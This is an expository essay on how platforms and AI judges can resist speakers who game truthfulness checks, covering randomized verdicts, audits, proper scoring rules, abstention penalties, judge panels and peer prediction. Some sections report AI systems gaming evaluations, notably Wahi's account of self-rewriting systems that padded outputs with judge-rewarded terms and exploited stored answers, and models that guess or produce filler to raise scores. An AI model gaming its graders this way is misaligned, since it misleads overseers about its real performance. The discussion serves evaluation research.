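Randomness can reduce what speakers gain by adapting. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and have high scores, and the other half are unqualified and have low scores. Passing is worth 1, and turning a low score into a high one costs 0.5. Any fixed rule ends up treating the two groups alike, so it is right half the time. If the judge instead passes every applicant with a high score and a randomly chosen half of those with low scores, raising a low score improves the chance of passing by 0.5. That gain only equals the cost, so applicants have no reason to raise their scores, and the judge is right 75 percent of the time.

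In the worked example at 1d, where no fixed bar was useful, the judge can apply this idea by passing each claim with a probability equal to its apparent support minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. Raising apparent support by 0.1 costs a speaker 0.1 and increases the chance of passing by at most 0.1, so speakers gain nothing by adapting.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* how a judge can get more accuracy from the same odds. A claim at the top of the scale passes 80 percent of the time, and a speaker whose claim starts above 0.2 would break even by raising it to the top. If the judge slightly worsens the odds for claims between 0.6 and the top, speakers with true claims will raise them to the top, while speakers with false ones still have no reason to. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best possible tests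 in their main model rely on it.

| Rule at a cost of 1d | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed bar on the scale | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Random rule, nobody adapts | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Random rule, true claims climb | 80% | 13% | 80% |

The climbing raises overall accuracy from 76 to 84 percent, but it takes effort from honest speakers. That effort averages 0.08 across all claims, which cancels the gain if we weigh effort and accuracy equally. This fits a theorem by Braverman and Garg, who subtract qualified people's effort from a rule's accuracy and prove that, under mild assumptions about how much effort adapting takes, the best rule by this measure gives nobody a reason to adapt. Their proof covers only judges that use a single feature.

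Random rules also help when faking is somewhat harder. At a cost of 2d, a fifth of the claims that passed a fixed bar at the top of the scale were false. Perez-Richet and Skreta's method would cut that to about 2 percent. But Perez-Richet and Skreta also prove that if the cost of faking is zero, readers can learn nothing from any test of this kind.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) extend the case for randomness to judges of any type with any number of features. The best random mixture of judges is never worse than the best single judge, because a mixture can put all its weight on that judge. They prove that the mixture is strictly better when the best single judge still makes errors and there are two equally good judges for which no single response by speakers is best against both. For example, one judge might be vulnerable to technical vocabulary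 and another to a conversational style, so a campaign that didn't know which one it would face would have to guess.

These results assume that each speaker gets one verdict. If the judge draws a new random number for every query, a speaker can resubmit a false claim until it passes. The platform could draw once per claim and keep the result, but it would then have to recognize a reworded claim as the same one.

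Random verdicts are also hard to defend in public. In the table above, between 20 and 40 percent of true claims fail, and two speakers who make the same accurate statement can get different verdicts. Designers will also be tempted to stop randomizing, because once speakers no longer adapt, the scores are undistorted and a fixed threshold of 0.6 would fit them perfectly. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed one creates this temptation. They suggest giving the judge noisier information instead, which can have a similar effect and may be easier to commit to.

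### Auditing a sample of claims

A platform may have a slow but reliable checker, such as a person with access to police records, that it can't afford to use on every claim. It can still use that checker on a random sample and penalize speakers whose claims fail. We need five quantities to work out how large the sample must be:

- g is what the speaker gains from a false claim compared with an honest one.
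- q is the share of claims that the platform audits.
- d is the chance that an audit detects a false claim.
- f is the chance that an audit wrongly flags a true claim.
- F is everything a speaker loses when an audit flags a claim, including the benefit of the original verdict.

A false claim brings an extra g but an expected penalty of qdF. An honest claim has an expected penalty of qfF, because audits make mistakes. Honesty is the better choice if g − qdF is less than −qfF, which we can rearrange as

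q(d − f)F > g.

With g = 1, F = 20, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the platform has to audit just over 1/15 of claims (about 6.7 percent). Rewording claims can make auditing much harder if it also misleads the auditor.

| Detection rate d | Audit rate needed | Honest speaker's expected loss per claim | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.07 | 1 in 300 |
| 0.4 | 14.3% | 0.14 | 1 in 140 |
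| 0.2 | 33.3% | 0.33 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.1 | 100%, and the speaker still breaks even | 1.00 | 1 in 20 |

At the lowest audit rate that deters lying, an honest speaker's expected loss is fg/(d − f), which doesn't depend on the penalty F. If the platform raises F from 20 to 200, it needs only a tenth as many audits, and the expected loss stays at 0.07. But the platform now wrongly penalizes one honest claim in 3,000, and the speaker loses 200 each time.

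This is an old problem in the economics of tax audits and law enforcement, where a government can also trade more checks for harsher penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add it to strategic classification. They find that a company that loses nothing from false accusations will choose the harshest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible. A planner who also cares about the people wrongly accused will choose milder penalties and more checks, assuming the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty.

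More checks may not be feasible, though. Auditing one in fifteen of the requests to Grok and Perplexity that Renault and colleagues counted would take roughly 13,000 audits a month. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a database of 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organizations checked between January 2019 and April 2024, or about 3,400 a month. Many of the requests probably concern the same claims, but a platform would still need much larger penalties or a cheaper auditor.

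Audits can recover information even when the threshold for accepting a claim can't be raised any further, because they make it harder to pass off a false claim. In a similar case, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that no fixed rule does better than ignoring the evidence, but that audits recover all of the evidence's value if they are error-free and cost nothing.

The best audit rate is the lowest one that deters false claims. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's basic model, no false claims are left to catch above that rate, so more audits only produce more false accusations, and at a high enough rate honest people stop taking part. With f = 0.05 and F = 20, an honest speaker loses q on average for each claim. If the platform has to audit a third of claims, anyone who would gain less than 0.33 from making a true statement is better off keeping quiet. When speakers differ in how much they lose by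 being caught, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best policy leaves some of them gaming the system, so a few remaining false claims don't mean that audits have failed.

Vague claims also weaken this defence. The deterrence condition compares a false claim with an honest one, but "violent crime is well down" may win the mayor of Norvale most of the same votes with no risk from an audit. If so, the mayor loses very little by dropping the false figure, and even rare audits will prompt a switch to the vague claim, but the correct figure of 12 percent may still never appear.

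Audits are harder to design when speakers compete for a limited number of places. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds a simple optimal audit policy when everyone above a threshold passes, but not when only the top few do. This suggests that a "supported" label that any claim can earn would be easier to audit than a list of the ten most reliable politicians.

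A successful audit programme also finds very few false claims, which can make it look like a waste of money. If the platform responds by cutting the audit rate, false claims become worthwhile again. The platform therefore has to commit to the rate, just as it has to commit to a reduced weight on the verdict.

### Tests that leave no reason to fake

Readers can also learn from audits how often a speaker disguises false claims. Perez-Richet and Skreta show how a judge could use this information, even if disguising a claim takes no effort or money and nobody is fined.

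Suppose a speaker makes 900 claims, of which 300 are true, and readers accept a claim if it is at least 50 percent likely to be true. The judge awards three grades:

| Grade | True claims | False claims | What readers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 0 | Accept |
| Middle | 100 | 100 | Accept |
| Low | 0 | 500 | Reject |

Readers accept 400 claims and are right about 800 of the 900, compared with 600 if they rejected everything.

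Now suppose the speaker makes some of the false claims look true, and readers know how many. Most claims with the middle grade are then false, so readers stop accepting that grade. To make up for the loss, the speaker has to get more false claims into the high grade, but readers will reject that grade too if most of its claims are false. The speaker can therefore add at most 200, which brings the total accepted back to 400, the same as without the disguise.

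Economists call such a test falsification-proof. In this example, it gives readers two thirds of the benefit of a perfect judge. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, when there are only two possible states, the best test with many grades gives readers at least half of that benefit, even if faking takes no effort and carries no penalty. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) adds that falsification-proof designs spare people the effort of gaming the test and remove the advantage of those who can game it more easily, which would help the volunteer campaign in the earlier example.

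The judge must deliberately give a third of true claims a middling grade, and readers need to know how much each speaker disguises. A public record of random audits could give a rough estimate of this for politicians who speak often, but hardly for someone who posts twice a year.

### Giving the judge better evidence

A judge can't detect a conflict with a document it isn't given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI answer which stated that the average cost of adding a second floor to a house couldn't be determined from the passages provided. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, it flagged that one contained a price range.

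Kumar and colleagues tested three language models as judges on a benchmark of claims with source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones. The judges scored 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the source and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with it, where chance is 50 percent. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it by 18.8 points, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

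Given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, a judge still found 98 percent of the errors it found with the full text. However, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the source undid 82 percent of the improvement in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that were justified).

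These experiments didn't involve speakers who were trying to fool the judge. In the rewording tests, a judge with the right evidence caught most false claims after a single random rewrite, but speakers who could choose the best of 15 rewrites could still fool it. Speakers can also still mislead the search for evidence.

### Fixed checks that outrank the model

Some checks don't require a language model's opinion. A program can compare the mayor's 40 percent with the 12 percent in the police records, and confident wording won't change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that such checks should be able to overrule a model's approval, and that the model should never be able to overrule them.

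Wahi's evidence comes from systems, mainly for reviewing contracts, that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions to improve their scores. In one case, the system filled its explanations with terms that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no better at finding problems in contracts. In about 50 rounds of rewriting, fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. These included six that lowered the pass rate, three that added instructions to read files or run commands, two that added too many examples, and one that replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder.

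The last rejection came from a canary case, a test item with an answer that no honest analysis would produce. Systems that had found the stored answers scored 100 percent on 47 contract cases, including the canary. Without access to the answers, the score was 68.1 percent. A platform could likewise plant claims with deliberately wrong reference verdicts to check whether an AI model has learned the answers to its truthfulness test.

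The rewriting system received the exact reason for each failed check and could try again, so it had some information about this defence. But Wahi reports experience from running these systems, not a controlled comparison, and none of the rejection categories covers wording tuned to the judge's preferences. Fixed checks also work only if the claim can be put into a form that a program can compare. A simple program might fail to interpret "four in every ten violent crimes are gone", and "well down" gives it no number to check. In such cases, a sensible rule would return "not checkable" rather than let the language model approve the claim.

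Kumar and colleagues found a similar limit in a small model that only tests whether one text follows from another. When given the source, the model found slightly more errors than a language-model judge and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, its balanced accuracy fell to 52.2 percent, close to chance. It would therefore be least reliable when speakers reword their claims.

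### Briefing the judge on persuasion

A claim's persuasion strategies may help a judge assess it before any evidence is available. Guo and colleagues used their database to identify 13 groups of these strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, and measured which tend to occur together. They gave this information to GPT-4o-mini, along with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The model then rated the believability of 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its training data ended.

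On a seven-point scale, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The AUC rose from 0.68 to about 0.81. The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap grew from 0.88 to 1.96 points with the full briefing, but shrank to 0.44 when it received the strategies without the reminder, because it became suspicious of true claims. (These figures for Gemini cover only claims about which it reported no factual knowledge.)

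The researchers also had an AI model write 2,000 false claims, some of them using the strategies from the briefing. The strategies raised the average believability for an unbriefed judge from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing the judge more than cancelled this gain and brought the most believable group down to about 2.36.

This is one of the few tests in which the writer had the same information as the judge. But the writer didn't revise its claims in response to the judge's ratings, the tactic that did the most damage in the rewording experiments. The test also included no true claims, so it doesn't show how many a briefed judge would reject under the same conditions. In the first experiment, all the false claims came from an AI model and all the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so some of the improvement may come from a difference in writing style that a speaker could remove.

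### Restating the claim before judging it

A language model could also restate each claim in plain words before it reaches the judge. If the judge receives only "violent crime in Norvale fell by 40 percent", the mayor gains nothing from tone, flattery or an appeal to authority.

Restating claims before judging them does not seem to have been tested directly against speakers who are trying to pass as truthful. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary changes of style rarely changed the verdicts of judges that already had good evidence, which suggests that restating would make little difference to such judges. It could even make a judge that relies on style easier to fool, since plain paraphrasing got many lies past Pfründer and colleagues' classifier. Designers would probably have to train such a judge on restated claims too.

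Restating a claim can't recover a number that the speaker left out. If a model changed the mayor's "well down" to "down by 40 percent", it would be adding a claim the mayor didn't make. If it kept the vague wording, the judge would still have the same problem.

### Using several judges

In practice, different judges make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much harder a panel is to fool than a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models together provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

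We can estimate the number of effective votes from n judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an r of 0.36 for a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data, which works out at about 2.6 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.8.

The panel in *SynthAVE* still did better than any of its members. Errors were also less correlated between models from different families (0.34) than between models from the same family (0.53), so a platform gains more from adding a model from a new family than from adding another prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all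 ten agreed.

None of these three studies let speakers respond to the panel. A campaign that could query the panel would look for claims that all the judges get wrong, and the unanimous verdict would then make readers more confident in those claims. Adding a different type of judge, such as a program that compares figures with official records, would probably protect readers better than adding a tenth language model.

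## Scoring confidence, coverage and past record

Audits and better evidence make it harder for a false claim to pass, but the mayor of Norvale can still say "violent crime is well down" at little risk. Most ratings count only false claims, so speakers lose nothing by being vague or staying silent. A lucky guess also gets the same verdict as a claim the mayor had good reason to believe. Designers can penalize vagueness, silence and guessing by scoring how sure speakers say they are, how much of a subject they cover, and how their earlier claims turned out.

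### Scoring confidence

When speakers attach a probability to each claim, a scoring rule assigns a number to that probability based on whether the claim turns out to be true. The rule is proper if speakers expect their best score from reporting the probability they believe.

The best-known proper rule is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The speaker's loss is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a speaker whose real belief is q, the expected loss is

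q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The speaker can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if r equals q. A campaign aide who is 70 percent sure of a crime figure therefore expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, but 0.30 by reporting certainty.

A small change to the formula would remove the incentive to report honestly. If the loss were the absolute difference between r and y, the aide would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

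When developers train an AI model on a proper score alone, the model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that such training may make a model's stated confidence more accurate but its answers less so. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right and reporting that probability.

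The paper proves that this works with any proper score whose loss is bounded. The logarithmic score's loss is unbounded, and an honest answer with an even chance of being right loses 0.69 on average while gaining only 0.5 for correctness. The model would again score higher by giving an answer to which it assigns no chance of being right.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Few politicians will say that they are 70 percent sure of something. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to state a probability. The question comes with a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Someone with a chance p of being right expects

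p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of 0, so a guess always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They want the makers of such tests to add thresholds, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if all the famous ones reward bluffing. They also want each question to state its threshold. A model that answers exactly when its confidence is above the stated threshold does best at every threshold, so developers don't need to agree on the right penalty.

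The KnowRL reward was a version of this rule with a threshold of two thirds and a point added to every result. It led some models to refuse nearly every question.

Thresholds and proper scores are closely related. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule so that, at threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. For a speaker who answers whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence r, averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the quadratic reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which in effect tests the speaker at every threshold at once.

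The rule gives a model a reason to decline when it is unsure, but the model must still estimate its confidence accurately and act on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without a given threshold, Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tends to answer once its confidence passes about 39 percent. When the researchers gave it a threshold, the model adjusted, but it gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

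### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a large public test with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining, so it is the threshold rule with t at 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. This rate measures how often the model guesses when it should have declined.

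The rates differ widely between models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

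Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it got about 65 percent of the questions right and 17 percent wrong, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. We can estimate from the published figures how three of the models would score, per 100 questions, under other penalties.

| Model | No penalty | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 3 | Mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
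| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The models' order in the first column is reversed in the last. Opus gives the most correct answers, but someone who must avoid mistakes would be better off with Argon, which gives the fewest and almost never guesses. The estimates assume that the models would behave the same way under every penalty, but Opus would probably decline to answer more often if the instructions included a 9-point penalty.

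The hallucination rate can also be gamed, because partial answers count as neither right nor wrong. A model with low confidence in an exact figure could lower its rate by giving an incomplete answer, much as a politician can make a vaguer claim.

Net scores have still risen quickly. At the test's launch a year earlier, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now score well above zero, even though the firm has since removed questions that became too easy.

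### Judges that mark down hedging

If a speaker is rewarded for admitting doubt, the judge must not mark answers down for expressing it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had five language models grade answers to trivia questions against the correct answer. It then added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the same answers. The table shows the share of 844 correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted.

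| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

People hardly reacted to the hedges. On a smaller sample, their accuracy was 87.3 percent for plain answers and 87.0 percent for hedged ones.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged (11.4 percent) than when they were plain (17.9 percent). Together, the two effects give a speaker who is 70 percent sure of an answer about a 70 percent chance of passing with a plain answer and 55 percent with a hedged one. A speaker trained or paid according to GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore soon stop hedging.

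Some of the hedges were strong. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could fairly treat as a refusal. The effect also varied with the source of the answers. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot by only 6.6 points.

Somewhat newer judges seem to resist confident wording better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of answers, made the worse one more assertive and the better one less so, and measured the share of correct verdicts that flipped. It was 5.9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3 percent for o4-mini and 11.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but 68.4 percent for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically as a judge.

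Even the low figures probably overstate the bias, because some verdicts change after any edit. Across all 12 kinds of change that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better still.

Hedging doesn't always count against a speaker. In Wu and colleagues' tests on claims from scientific papers, cautious wording made judges slightly more likely to accept false claims. The difference may be that those edits softened the claim itself, whereas "I'm not sure, but" expresses the speaker's doubt without changing the claim. A judge that reads both kinds of hedge as part of the text will score confidence inconsistently. It would be safer to remove the hedge, have the judge rate the claim alone, and use a formula to score the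 speaker's stated confidence separately.

### Counting what a speaker leaves out

Confidence scores apply only to claims that a speaker makes, and a speaker can do well on them by saying very little. A measure called F1@K puts a price on saying little. It combines two quantities:

- Precision is S/T, the share of a speaker's T claims that the judge supports.
- Recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain.

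F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. The table uses K = 20.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | – | 0 | 0 |
| Five true claims | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Twenty claims, sixteen of them true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five relevant true claims and fifteen irrelevant true ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

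With this measure, abstaining clearly lowers a model's score. Luo and colleagues used it to compare training methods, and Qwen3-8B's average fell from 65.6 to 30.2 (out of 100) after it was trained to abstain. The other three models they trained this way lost between 23 and 37 points.

But the measure also encourages guessing. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, adding any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score. With K = 20, a speaker with five certain facts who adds fifteen guesses, each with a 50% chance of being true, raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.63 but makes seven or eight false statements on average. Designers who want fewer errors would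 have to give precision more weight or subtract points for each mistake.

The right K also depends on the question. If someone asks only how much violent crime fell, an answer that gives just the correct figure scores less than 0.1 when K is 20.

The last row of the table describes the most serious problem. The speaker decides which claims count towards the 20, so it can earn full marks with filler claims, which models already produce when developers train them on a truthfulness score.

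### Questions the speaker did not choose

Someone else should therefore decide what a complete answer covers. Norvale publishes figures for 12 kinds of crime. Suppose the judge scores the mayor only on those 12. A mayor who announces only that burglary, car theft and vandalism are down has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/12, so the score is 0.40. Adding true sentences about the police budget doesn't raise the score, and neither does adding "Violent crime is well down", because it gives none of the 12 figures. An uncheckable statement, of the kind some Italian politicians may have moved towards after a fact-check, would count as a blank.

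A fixed list also reveals selective truth, which is missed when sentences are judged one at a time. With the list, the nine figures that the mayor left out appear in the result.

Developers of AI tests have gone furthest with this idea. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions for each run, so a model can't have learned the answers in advance. Some questions come from Wikipedia, which most large models have seen in training, so an ideal model should answer them. Others ask about things that don't exist, and an ideal model should refuse those. A model that always answers or always declines will therefore fail one of the two kinds. Generating new questions can make results vary from one set to the next, so Bang and colleagues had to check that different sets gave similar scores.

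Private questions serve the same purpose. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions secret, and across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. The public questions therefore don't seem to have leaked into training enough to matter.

Tests that check for particular facts can also reveal omissions that an error count would miss. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software. Artificial Analysis traced the drop to answers that more often left out key facts.

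Politicians can't be forced to take a test, but a newspaper could send every candidate the same 12 questions and print a blank beside each one a candidate didn't answer. Candidates who didn't answer would lose something if readers noticed the blanks and thought less of them for it. The choice of questions would also become a political fight, since questions about crimes that rose last year would favor the challenger.

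### Keeping a record

A verdict on one claim is weak evidence of whether the speaker is usually honest. Readers need a record of many claims to check whether the statements that a speaker calls 70 percent likely come true about 70 percent of the time, which forecasters call calibration.

Tracking a speaker's record also makes rewording less useful. In the persuasion study described earlier, about 76 percent of false FEVER claims had at least one version that got past RoBERTa. If a speaker makes 20 false claims, finds the best wording for each, and the results are independent, all 20 would pass only 0.4 percent of the time, and the judge would catch three or more 89 percent of the time. If the same judge wrongly rejects 5.7 percent of true claims, which was its overall error rate before any rewording, an honest speaker making 20 true claims would have three or more rejected only about 10 percent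 of the time.

The assumption of independence fails if a team finds one reliable blind spot in the judge and uses it for all 20 claims. A long record is then no better than a short one. Most dishonest speakers also mix true claims with false ones, which makes them harder to distinguish from unlucky honest speakers.

Predictions avoid some of these problems. If the mayor says that Norvale will record fewer than 2,000 violent crimes next year, the published count will settle the matter, and clever wording can't change the count. This works only if the mayor names a number and a date, so a record of settled predictions also gives no credit for vague claims.

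Speakers can improve their record by choosing easy claims. Under the quadratic score, an honest speaker with belief q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a belief of 0.7 and about 0.01 for a belief of 0.99. Someone who makes 10 predictions at 0.7 and adds 90 at 0.99 cuts their average expected loss from 0.21 to 0.03 without knowing any more about the first 10.

A better method is to score each prediction by how much it improves on a baseline, such as last year's rate or the average of other forecasters. If the baseline probability is b and the speaker's honest belief is q, the speaker expects an improvement of (q − b)². Predicting what everybody already expects scores zero. A speaker who knows something others don't can expect a positive score but gets zero by staying silent, so this method also discourages silence.

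Fact-checkers' archives are poor records of a politician's truthfulness because the share of false ratings partly reflects which claims journalists chose to check. A random sample of the politician's checkable statements would be fairer, and somewhat harder for the politician to fill with easy claims.

The other way to escape a bad record is to change identity. A mayor can't easily do this, but a campaign can make its worst claims through a supporter's anonymous account and open a new one when readers stop believing it. Platforms can respond by giving new accounts little credit until they have built up a record, though this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. AI models change identity whenever a developer releases a new version. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses nearly three times as often as Gemini 4 Argon, so a good record for one is a weak guide to the other. A record for the developer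 would last longer but would describe each model less accurately.

Readers also have to see the record, since the people in Jones and colleagues' experiment punished only the bad advice they found out about. The speaker must also expect to need the record again. A speaker in the last week before retirement gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by protecting it.

### When persuasion is worth more than the score

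A proper score makes honesty the best policy for someone who cares only about the score. The mayor also wants to be believed. Suppose the mayor gains v × r from reporting a probability r, because more confident claims win more votes, and loses k × (r − y)² under the quadratic score. The report that serves the mayor best is

r = q + v/(2k),

up to a maximum of 1. With k at 1 and v at 0.2, a mayor who is 70 percent sure says 80 percent. With v at 0.6, the mayor claims to be certain.

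Raising the stakes of the score shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. To keep it to 0.05 or less, k has to be at least ten times v. Readers who knew v and k could subtract the exaggeration, except from reports of certainty, which can come from speakers with different levels of confidence. Votes distort the threshold rule in a similar way. If a mistake loses 3 points but making the claim at all brings in votes worth 1 extra point, the speaker gains by making the claim once their confidence passes 50 percent, instead of 75.

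These calculations also assume that something outside the speaker's control determines whether the claim is counted as true. A proper score rewards an honest forecast of that verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge gives the verdict, and the speaker has found a wording that gets a false claim accepted 76 percent of the time. The speaker then scores best by reporting a probability of 0.76 for a claim it knows is false. Under the threshold rule at 0.75, the lie scores slightly above zero on average. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests already use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a confident bluff.

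Official records are a safer basis, though a mayor who can influence how the police classify assaults can make a prediction about violent crime appear correct in those records. Records also can't resolve every claim. Norvale can count its officers and its crimes, but no later figure will show whether the 500 new officers caused the fall in crime.

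## Comparing independent reports instead of asking for a verdict

When no record can settle a claim, such as the mayor's claim that the new officers caused the fall in crime, a newspaper could ask several people who have studied the question and compare their answers. Peer prediction methods do this by scoring each report on how well it helps predict other people's reports, without using the right answer. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), these methods suit questions where the truth doesn't exist, as with personal preferences, or is too distant or expensive to observe.

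### Scoring one report against another

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. To see how it works, suppose two criminologists, Ana and Ben, separately study whether the new officers caused the fall. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and that each criminologist is right 90 percent of the time.

If Ana concludes "yes", the chance that Ben does too is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The newspaper knows these numbers, so it treats a "yes" from Ana as a prediction that Ben will say "yes" with probability 0.82, and a "no" as a prediction of 0.18. Once Ben has answered, it applies the quadratic score to that prediction. If Ana believes "yes" and Ben is honest, she expects to lose 0.15 by saying "yes" and 0.56 by saying "no".

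Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither criminologist gains by lying if the other is honest. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that it is one of many equilibria, and uninformative ones can give scores at least as high. If Ana and Ben both say "yes" whatever they find, each loses only 0.03. The method also fails if Ana's findings have no statistical connection to Ben's, because they then can't help her predict what he will report.

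Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method has a practical problem too, since the newspaper must know in advance how likely each answer is and how often the criminologists agree. In 2004, Drazen Prelec had proposed a way around this, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score as the sum of two parts:

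- The information score is log(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. It is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted.
- The prediction score is highest when the respondent's predicted shares match the real ones.

A maths puzzle shows why it can be useful to reward surprisingly common answers. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds one rotation. The people who set the puzzle for the American SAT exam in 1982 got it wrong.

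Suppose the correct answer to a question is 4, but 70 percent of an audience says 3 and 30 percent says 4, so a majority vote would pick 3. The first group expects 5 percent of people to say 4. The second group knows how tempting 3 is and expects only 20 percent to say 4. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 7.6 percent, so the answer 4 is about four times as common as predicted and has an information score of about 1.4. The answer 3 is less common than predicted and scores −0.25.

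The puzzle comes from a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which applies peer prediction to language models. The intuition, as Qiu and colleagues explain in their slides, is that someone who knows more can work out what a less informed person will say, but not the other way round.

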